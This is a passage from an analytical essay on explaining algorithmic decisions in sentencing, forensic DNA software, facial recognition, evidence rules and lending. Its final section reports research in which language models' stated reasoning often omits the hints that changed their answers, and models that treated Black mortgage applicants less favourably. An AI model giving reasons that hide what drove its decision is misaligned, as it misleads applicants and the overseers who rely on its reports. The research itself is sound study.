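The limits on use are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider the scores but not rely on them. A defendant can rarely check which of these a judge did.

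Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of the tool was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss its history and accuracy.

### Idaho's open calculations

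Idaho removed the trade-secret obstacle by statute. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that supports disclosure, calls the statute the first state law specifically on the transparency of pre-trial risk assessment tools and says it took effect on 1 July 2019 (*Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments*, 2019). The Idaho Code lets the public inspect all the documents and data that the builder used to create or validate a tool. If a court has considered the tool in someone's case, that person may review all the calculations and data behind their score.

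If the score comes from a points table, this disclosure would let a defendant recompute it by hand. For a large machine-learning model, "all calculations" could mean millions of multiplications that no defendant could follow. The statute requires disclosure but does not require an intelligible summary. A defence expert might well use a feature attribution to produce such a summary, and could check it against the disclosed material.

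But the law would not have helped someone in Loomis's position, because the definition in the Idaho Code's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* covers tools that inform recommendations on bail or conditions of release, not sentencing.

The law as passed gives outsiders the material to look for bias but doesn't make the tool's builder responsible for finding it. The legislator who introduced the original bill writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that it would have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected classes before anyone used it.

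### Opening DNA software

Forensic software raises a different problem, because prosecutors use it to prove who committed the crime. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett took as he fled. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to both items.

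TrueAllele does probabilistic genotyping. It uses a statistical model to interpret samples that contain very little DNA or a mixture from several people, where some of a person's DNA may be missing and stray fragments may appear. The result is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

*E* is the DNA data, *H*<sub>1</sub> is the hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample, and *H*<sub>2</sub> is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable under *H*<sub>1</sub> as under *H*<sub>2</sub>. The odds that the defendant contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1.

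At a hearing on whether the method was accepted science, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and development records before cross-examining the company's co-founder. The trial judge refused, but three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Under the ruling, if prosecutors use an expert who relies on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can obtain the code, test records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order that keeps the material from competitors.

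To assess that need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett met the test with a detailed statement from a systems engineer who had reviewed similar programs.

The judges' main concern was that a sound statistical method can be badly programmed. No independent study had checked whether TrueAllele's code correctly implemented its method, and the judges had examples of what such checks can find. In 2008, New Jersey's highest court ordered a breathalyser maker to open its code, and reviewers found significant errors. A federal judge later gave a defence team access to New York City's own DNA program. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the review revealed a flaw that tended to overestimate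 the likelihood of guilt.

The third example was STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The judges wrote that forced disclosure had led analysts to find errors that produced misleading results. The Markup reports that STRmix's makers have acknowledged bugs affecting 60 cases in Australia, but STRmix (2021) said that some statements about the software in the Pickett briefs were wrong.

An attribution could easily miss errors of this kind. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program multiplies likelihood ratios from three places in the genome: 100, 50 and 0.01. The correct result is 50, but a bug makes the program skip the third place, the only one that favours the defendant, so it reports 5,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the three places contribute 2, 1.7 and 0 to the reported result. This attribution accurately describes the program's calculation, but a place that carried no information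 would also get a zero. To find the bug, someone has to read the code or run samples with known answers.

### Access and admissibility since Pickett

Other courts have admitted such evidence without requiring disclosure of the code. In *State v. Royheem Deeds* (2026), the Dodge County Superior Court in Georgia held that the prosecution didn't have to produce TrueAllele's code because it didn't possess it, and found that the program could be validated without the code. In March 2026, a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about reliability in *US v. Anderson*. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, which strongly favours the ruling, quotes its conclusion that "TrueAllele is reliable enough to be admissible at trial."

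Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings admitting the program and nine appeal decisions upholding its reliability. The count is the company's own. These rulings address a different question from the one in *Pickett*, because a court can find software reliable enough for a jury to hear about it and still let the defence look for mistakes.

Although New Jersey has shown an interest in disclosure, its Superior Court denied a motion to exclude DNA results from two versions of STRmix in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025).

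The Georgia judge's position is reasonable where many tests have used samples like the one in the case. Testing measures how often the software is wrong, which nobody can learn just by reading the code. But an error that occurs only with an unusual mixture may never appear in a test, and reading the code may be the only way to find it. A defendant whose sample is unusual therefore has a much better argument for seeing the code than one whose sample is much like those in the validation studies.

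### Facial recognition

New Jersey's highest court was less willing to order disclosure about software that police use to find a suspect. In 2023 an appeals panel had ordered prosecutors to give a defendant named Arteaga thirteen items about the facial recognition search that led to his arrest. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they couldn't provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

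A trial judge later ordered prosecutors to disclose the same thirteen items to Tybear Miles, whom a grand jury had charged with murder in Jersey City. Prosecutors appealed, and in June the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously upheld part of the order and reversed part of it in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) (Appellate Law NJ, *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court*, 2026). Prosecutors must disclose that police used facial recognition, but not proprietary information such as source code, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*. Justice Fasciale, who wrote the opinion, had also written *Pickett* as an appeals judge.

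Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. In an analysis for EPIC, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, Lesley (2026) emphasises that prosecutors must also provide information about how they used the technology, which the court called "necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial." The state attorney general's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defendants were "not automatically entitled" to burdensome proprietary information.

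In facial recognition cases, information about the search may be more useful than an explanation of the match. These systems usually return a ranked list of similar faces, and a person then chooses whom to investigate. Police records might show that the image was blurred, that several other people ranked higher than the defendant, or that an officer picked him from far down the list. A heat map over his eyes and jaw wouldn't show any of this.

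### The stalled federal rule

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. If an expert relies on AI, the judge examines the AI as part of the expert's method. It is less clear what happens when the witness is a technician who ran the software but knows nothing about how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to address such cases. The rule would require the side offering AI evidence to meet the same standards even without an expert witness.

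After public comments, the committee rewrote the proposal. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice. Under the accompanying draft note, if nobody can explain a system's results, a judge should usually find that the system has not been shown to be reliable. The side offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies.

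Under this draft, evidence of performance could sometimes make up for a missing explanation, but not the other way around. A SHAP chart might help an expert describe why a system gave one answer, but it would not include an error rate, and the judge would still have to ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. The draft note also lists representative training data, independent evaluation and the ability to reproduce the output among the factors to consider.

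None of this is in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had consulted technology experts. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee also took no action in June. By then, any version was at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October to evaluate whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

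An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) illustrates the gap. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly work, but observes that none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Judging by its title, his article proposes the hearsay rule as the solution. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

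Even if the courts adopted Rule 707, it would do little about risk scores, because the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply to sentencing or bail decisions. Wisconsin's rules don't apply at sentencing either, which is why the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to consider Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at a trial.

### Police decisions in Europe

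In the EU, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process personal data to deal with crime. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. It also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

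The Law Enforcement Directive gives a suspect a weaker right to an explanation than the GDPR gives a refused borrower. The directive's right of access doesn't include "meaningful information about the logic involved", and only its non-binding recital 38 mentions an explanation of the decision. If an officer seriously reviews a score before acting on it, Article 11, on automated decisions, probably doesn't apply. The AI Act's right to an explanation could provide some of what is missing once it takes effect for systems used in policing and the courts.

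The EU's highest court has gone further for airline passenger screening. Under an EU directive, police compare passengers' data with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the court held that the term "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

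Their second reason was that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. The officer who must review each match individually would then have nothing to review, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy, particularly if she wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

A police force might reply that it trains its model once, freezes it and computes Shapley values for every match. Freezing the model would answer the objection to criteria that change by themselves. The Shapley values answer the objection about opacity less well, because the reviewing officer needs to know whether there is a good reason to suspect this passenger. They might attribute the match to her paying in cash and booking late, but they wouldn't explain why those facts together made her suspicious, or show how often people who do both turn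 out to be innocent.

Under the judgment, the passenger must also be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities needn't reveal the criteria themselves at that point. If she sues, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the program operates. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

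### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

A defendant can't compute an attribution for his COMPAS score, because that would require running the program. Researchers have had to work from records, mainly those that ProPublica journalists collected on thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. These records include the defendants' scores and criminal histories, but not all their answers to the COMPAS questionnaire.

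Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula from these data. They looked at the lowest scores that people of each age received, assuming that little besides age had raised those scores. The lowest scores fell with age along a curve, although Northpointe's published description implied a straight line. The researchers then subtracted this curve from everyone's scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race made little difference to how well they could predict it.

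"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" partially reconstructed COMPAS and concluded that it need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. ProPublica had concluded otherwise, using a statistical model that assumed a simpler relationship between age and the score. Both teams were explaining models they had built themselves, not COMPAS, and a wrong assumption about age distorted the apparent effect of race. A defence expert who fits a model to COMPAS scores and computes Shapley values for it takes the same risk, and cannot check the answer against the real program. The partial reconstruction also doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because criminal records reflect whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes.

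It is much easier to match the tool's accuracy than to reconstruct its formula. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used the Broward data to predict who would be arrested again within two years:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression with seven inputs | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression with age and number of previous convictions only | 66.8% |

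One of the justices in *Loomis* cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Such results are a good reason to question what the secret part of the formula contributes, but they don't show what produced a particular defendant's score. Two equally accurate models can still give the same defendant different scores.

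Loomis might have learned more about how COMPAS used sex from a single run of the tool than from either study. He said it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said it applied the same assessment to everyone and then compared each person with others of the same sex. If men tend to have higher raw scores than women, the first method would raise a man's rating and the second would lower it. Running the program again with only the entry for sex changed would have shown which way the rating moved.

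### Three ways to challenge a score

A defendant who objects to a risk score may mean that the inputs are wrong, that the tool doesn't work for people like him, or that the score shouldn't count at all. These objections need different evidence:

| Objection | What an attribution can contribute | What would be stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are wrong | Shows which answers to check first | The correct record and a new score computed from it |
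| The tool is invalid for people like me | Almost nothing | A validation study on a similar population |
| The score shouldn't count | Can reveal that it rests on something the judge should disregard or treat differently | The legal purpose of the decision and the purpose of the tool |

The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of questionnaires would contain at least one error, but most of these errors wouldn't affect the risk scores. The developer says the general risk score uses only six inputs, and the chance of an error in at least one of six is about 6%. A defendant with limited time to check the answers would benefit from knowing which six inputs the score uses.

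Rudin, Wang and Coker found people in the Broward data with low scores for violence despite serious criminal records, possibly because someone had entered their histories incorrectly. They also discuss Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after a COMPAS assessment that contained a mistake. He found the mistake but couldn't show how much it mattered, because the weights were secret.

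An attribution would only roughly show a defendant whether correcting an error in his record would change his score. Suppose a tool adds 0.1 to the raw score for each previous arrest up to five, and nothing after that. The defendant has 12 arrests on file and the reference person has two, so the attribution for arrests is 0.3. Four of the 12 turn out to be his brother's, but correcting the figure to eight wouldn't change the score. With a different tool, the same correction might move him from "high" to "medium". The court should therefore have the score recomputed with the correct answers, which doesn't require disclosing the formula.

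The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed evidence on COMPAS that varied by place and by scale. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. New York found the tool's results satisfactory. ProPublica's analysis suggested that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, but Northpointe disputed this.

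Suppose 60% of people with a score of eight reoffend in the national sample, but only 30% do in the defendant's county. The attribution for his score would be the same whichever rate applied, because it describes how the tool calculated his score, not how often people with that score reoffend. To object that the national rate doesn't apply in his county, he needs local data on what happened to people with similar scores. The draft note to Rule 707 would lead a judge to ask for similar data.

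An attribution is most useful for the objection that a factor shouldn't count. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. A judge who sees only a tall bar labelled "violent recidivism risk" may assume that the defendant has been violent. A list of the factors behind the score would correct that.

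Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature, while risk tools give young defendants higher scores. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, estimated that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS violence score. They argue that sentencing judges must be told this in a form they can easily understand. That seems right, since otherwise a judge could reduce a 19-year-old's sentence because of his youth and then increase it for a high risk score that is largely due to his age.

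The defendant can sometimes make this kind of objection without an attribution. A sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was and how much he is to blame, and a forecast of future arrests measures neither. The Wisconsin justices relied on that argument when they ruled that a score may not determine the severity of a sentence.

### Do explanations change how people use the scores?

Whether judges would use such a list well is a separate question, and the best-known experiments didn't involve judges. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. They ran a similar experiment about loans. Participants saw a short profile, and most groups also saw a risk tool's prediction. One group also got an explanation of which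 features had made the predicted risk notably higher or lower. This is close to what a feature attribution would give a judge.

Seeing a prediction generally made people's estimates more accurate. But people couldn't reliably judge how accurate the tool or their own estimates were under any of the conditions, including the one with explanations. They didn't adjust how much they relied on the tool according to whether it was right, and race affected how they responded to it. The participants had no legal training and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so the results may not apply in a courtroom. The results do match the findings with clinicians, who also had trouble recognising bad advice when an explanation came with it.

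Studies with judges have mostly tested whether seeing a risk score changes their decisions. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written case about a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. The same risk information made judges more likely to imprison the poor defendant and less likely to imprison the affluent one. Judges evidently combined the score with their own ideas, and an attribution for the score would have been the same for both defendants.

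Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, ran a randomised trial in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a pretrial risk tool's results in only some cases. Providing these results had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The tool was a simple points system with published weights, so secrecy can't explain why it made so little difference.

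Neither study varied the explanation while keeping the score the same. As in a test of a credit notice, an experiment could plant different faults in the case files: a wrong arrest count, a tool validated on the wrong population, and a high score due mostly to youth. An attribution should help judges spot the wrong count and the effect of youth. It contains no relevant evidence about whether the tool was validated on the right population. If it still made judges more confident in that tool's score, courts would have a reason to keep it out of sentencing reports and leave it to the defence expert.

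## Choosing between explaining a complex model and using an interpretable one

Many difficulties with attributions arise because they explain a complex model from outside. An organisation can avoid some of these difficulties by using an interpretable model from the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

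### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that an explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because it would then reproduce the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the one she received is wrong.

She also thinks organisations usually gain little from a complex model. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a count of late payments, simple and complex models often predict about equally well. If many different models fit the data well, at least one of them is probably simple. Finding it can take more work, and companies have a commercial reason to sell formulas that customers can't copy.

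Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable options are. This would take most lenders little extra work, since they often train a simple model for comparison anyway.

Her first argument works best against methods such as LIME, which explain one model by fitting another. Baseline Shapley values come from running the lender's own model, so they avoid the errors of a poorly fitted substitute. They can still mislead because they leave things out and depend on the reference.

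An interpretable model may also need summarising. A table of 12 factors fits on one page, but an additive model with 652 inputs has 652 curves, and the lender still has to pick about four reasons. However, an auditor can check those reasons against the curves without running further tests.

People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with a model's help. People who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it had made a large error. The FCA found much the same with credit applicants who saw the exact rule behind a refusal.

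### How an additive model learns its curves

In a traditional scorecard, an analyst divides each factor into ranges and a statistical program assigns the points. A generalised additive model learns a whole curve for each input:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_m(x_m)$$

Here *p* is the probability of default, β<sub>0</sub> is a constant and *f*<sub>i</sub> is the curve for input *i*. One popular version is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft. It builds the curves as follows:

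1. Start with the same prediction for everyone.
2. Take one input and fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using that input alone.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's correction to the predictions.
4. Do the same with the next input, and go round all the inputs many times.
5. Add up all the trees for each input. The result is a curve made of small steps.

Each tree uses only one input, so the effect of one input can't depend on another. As with a scorecard, an input's contribution is *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *f*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub>), whatever order the lender switches the inputs in. If the curve for the age of a credit file is at 0.9 for a one-year-old file and 0.2 for a ten-year-old one, an applicant with the newer file gets 0.7 for that factor when the older file is the reference. The lender does one subtraction per factor instead of running the model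 up to a million times.

Developers can add terms for a few pairs of inputs that interact. Anyone can still look up the effect of a pair in a table, but the lender has to decide whether to name the combination or divide its effect between the two inputs.

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective was of this type (Caruana et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Its asthma term was separate and visible, so an expert could correct it without rebuilding the rest of the model.

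### What a monotonic constraint guarantees

The Wells Fargo researchers built their model so that more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. This is a monotonic constraint, which means that as an input rises, the model's output can only move in one direction or stay the same.

A model made of decision trees can be required never to predict a lower risk because a person has more late payments. The program enforces this rule as it builds each tree, rejecting any split that would break it. It also limits the estimates in each branch, often at the midpoint between the estimates for the two groups the split creates, so that later splits can't break the rule either. If every tree obeys the rule, the sum of the trees does too.

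Suppose an applicant has more late payments than the reference person. Replacing the reference person's number with hers can't lower the risk, whatever the other inputs are. So every difference that the Shapley formula averages for late payments is zero or positive, and the average is too. The lender can therefore safely say that she had too many late payments.

A monotonic constraint guarantees only the direction of an input's effect. If inputs interact, the size of that effect still depends on the other inputs' values, so a lender can't read a ranking of reasons directly from a constrained model that isn't additive. A lender that wants both a guaranteed direction and a readable ranking can put monotonic constraints on an additive model.

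A constraint can also be wrong. If people who never use their credit cards default slightly more often than people who use them a little, a rule that risk must rise with utilisation would hide the difference.

### Exact contributions can still give different reasons

Suppose a lender records how much of her total credit limit an applicant uses and how much of the limit on her largest card. In its data, the two percentages are the same for almost everyone. Two additive models then predict equally well:

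- Model A adds 0.06 log-odds of default for each percentage point of total utilisation and ignores the largest card.
- Model B adds 0.03 for each point of total utilisation and 0.03 for each point on the largest card.

Both add 0.4 for each late payment. An applicant has four late payments, and both of her utilisation figures are 80%. Narrowly approved applicants average one late payment and 50% utilisation on both measures. All applicants average half a late payment and 30%. Her contributions are:

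| | Compared with narrowly approved applicants | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | | |
| Total utilisation | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Late payments | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Model B** | | |
| Total utilisation | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Utilisation of largest card | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Late payments | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Both models give her the same score, and every number in the table is exact. But when the lender compares her with narrowly approved applicants, her main reason is utilisation under model A and late payments under model B. If the lender uses model B and compares her with all applicants instead, late payments drop from the first reason to the last.

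The data can't show which model is right, so the choice in effect depends on the training method. A method that penalises extra inputs tends to keep one of the two measures, while an explainable boosting machine tends to divide the effect between them. The choice matters to the applicant if she pays off only her largest card, because part of the benefit depends on whether the model uses the figure for that card.

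Merging the two measures into one factor before the calculation solves the problem here, because utilisation then comes first in every case. It wouldn't work for correlated inputs that mean different things, such as income and years in the same job, because a notice that merged them would be too vague.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO released data on 10,459 applicants for home equity lines of credit and invited researchers to build explainable models. Each record has 23 inputs, and the task is to predict whether the borrower will be at least 90 days late within two years. Rudin's team entered a model that sorts the inputs into groups, calculates a small additive score for each group and combines the scores. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen et al., 2021) describes the model and reports accuracy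 comparable to that of black-box models.

Published models of these data, from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees, mostly classify slightly over 70% of applicants correctly. If a researcher tests a model on a fifth of the records, about 2,100 people, the standard error of its accuracy is about one percentage point. Many of the reported differences between models are no larger than that.

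The result supports Rudin, but this dataset is an easy case for her argument because it has few inputs and experts had already processed them. One input is a risk estimate that combines other credit information, so part of the complexity is hidden inside it. A refused applicant who learns that this estimate was too low still doesn't know what lowered it.

Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015). Several were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, especially combinations of different models. But logistic regression is a weak standard for interpretable models, because it normally fits a straight line to each input. *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2022) improves logistic regression by adding simple rules taken from small decision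 trees, and reports accuracy competitive with random forests.

In the largest recent comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets from many fields, including credit. They ran 68,500 models in total and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

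The FinRegLab study is the best evidence that complex models are more accurate than simple ones in consumer lending. But its complex models also used about 15 times as many inputs, so the accuracy gap combines the effects of more data and a more flexible model. Comparing the complex models with an additive model that had learned curves and used all the inputs would have been a fairer test of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

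If a gap in accuracy remains, it affects people as well as profits. A less accurate model usually makes more mistakes, including refusing loans to people who would have repaid, and those people may well care more about getting the loan than about how well the refusal is explained.

A more accurate model may not benefit everyone equally. Fuster and colleagues used US mortgage data in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. New data, such as bank account records, may also widen access, and an additive model can use them too. A lender that defends a complex model because it widens access should therefore show how many more creditworthy people the model approves than the best interpretable model trained on the same inputs, and who those people are.

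### What bank supervisors accept

Bank supervisors in the United States and Canada don't require interpretable models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

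The agencies count complexity as a source of risk, and they recommend stricter checks for models that matter more to the business. Where it is less practical for a bank to examine the theory behind a model's design, they suggest alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore use attributions in its validation, though the agencies don't name a method or say how accurate it must be. They also recommend comparing predictions with outcomes and having independent experts challenge the model. If a vendor won't share its code, the bank should still learn about the model's design, development data and performance.

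Passing validation does not show that an applicant received the right reasons. The Federal Reserve and other agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model could predict defaults very well and pass validation while the software that writes applicants' notices lists the wrong factors.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The three agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

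On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners. It covers credit decisions and, following an executive order, uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests that banks base their controls on the possible consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The framework is mostly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the others.

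Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a particular use of AI. The law firm adds that, in the OCC's view, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but may make an outcome harder to explain. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the framework isn't binding, but that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

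Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also finds the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk. This second criticism has some basis, because the OCC says banks need not define a separate risk appetite (how much risk they will accept) for AI, but Morrison Foerster reports that the governance section suggests boards may set one.

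Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than the guarantee, because lenders already owe applicants specific and accurate reasons under ECOA, but an applicant can't check whether those reasons match the model. Better Markets (2026) pointed out the ECOA requirement in an August submission to Democrats on a congressional committee, which also asked for the April guidance to cover generative and agentic AI.

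OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, will apply its *Guideline E-23* from 1 May 2027. According to Mondaq, the guideline covers every type of model and doesn't prohibit any modelling approach. After institutions asked for more help with explainability, OSFI added advice on it for every stage of a model's life. How much an institution must do depends on its size, complexity and the risks it takes.

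The Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, published a paper that reaches a similar conclusion, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract defines explainability as how far a person can explain a model's output to another human. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists the paper's concerns about current explanation methods: they can be inaccurate or unstable, may not hold for a wider population, and cannot be checked against a known right answer. A rule that every model must be fully explainable could therefore be hard to meet for complex models. Supervisors can restrict those models or, as the US and Canadian guidance mostly does, accept other safeguards.

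### Can anyone compute attributions for a language model?

A large language model could read a loan application with its supporting documents and write "approve" or "refuse". Model-agnostic methods still work in principle. The lender can replace the applicant's income with a reference person's, run the model again and see whether a refusal becomes less likely. With ten fields, calculating exact Shapley values means running the model on 1,024 versions of the application.

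The practical problems are greater than with a scoring model:

- **Random answers.** The same application may get different decisions on different runs. If the vendor doesn't provide the probability of each answer, the lender has to estimate it by repetition. With 100 runs, the standard error of a refusal rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, and ten fields would need 102,400 runs per applicant.
- **Wording.** The lender's instructions and the order of the fields can also affect the answer. They are the same for the applicant and the reference person, so they get no attribution, even if different instructions would have produced an approval.
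- **Free text.** An attribution to single words in a bank statement or a letter means little to a reader. Grouping the text by the facts it contains requires someone to decide what those facts are.
- **Updates.** A vendor may change or retire the model before the lender has computed its reasons.

A lender that uses a language model only for a few difficult cases could run these calculations, but one that uses it for thousands of applications a day would probably have to use rougher estimates and test how stable they are.

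### Whether the stated reasons match the decision

Asking the language model for its reasons instead may not reveal how it reached the decision, even though it will answer in clear English. Reasons it writes after the decision can't have influenced that decision, while reasoning it writes beforehand may have influenced it but can still omit something important.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The study asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, so a lender would have to test the one it uses.

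In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri and colleagues asked language models to predict default from real loan data without any training examples. They then compared the reasons the models gave with SHAP values computed for the same predictions. The models recognised some important signs of financial risk, but their stated reasons often didn't match the SHAP values. SHAP isn't a perfect standard, but a lender who finds such a mismatch has no good evidence that the stated reasons are accurate.

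Protected characteristics make the problem more serious. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen and colleagues took real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. The language models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

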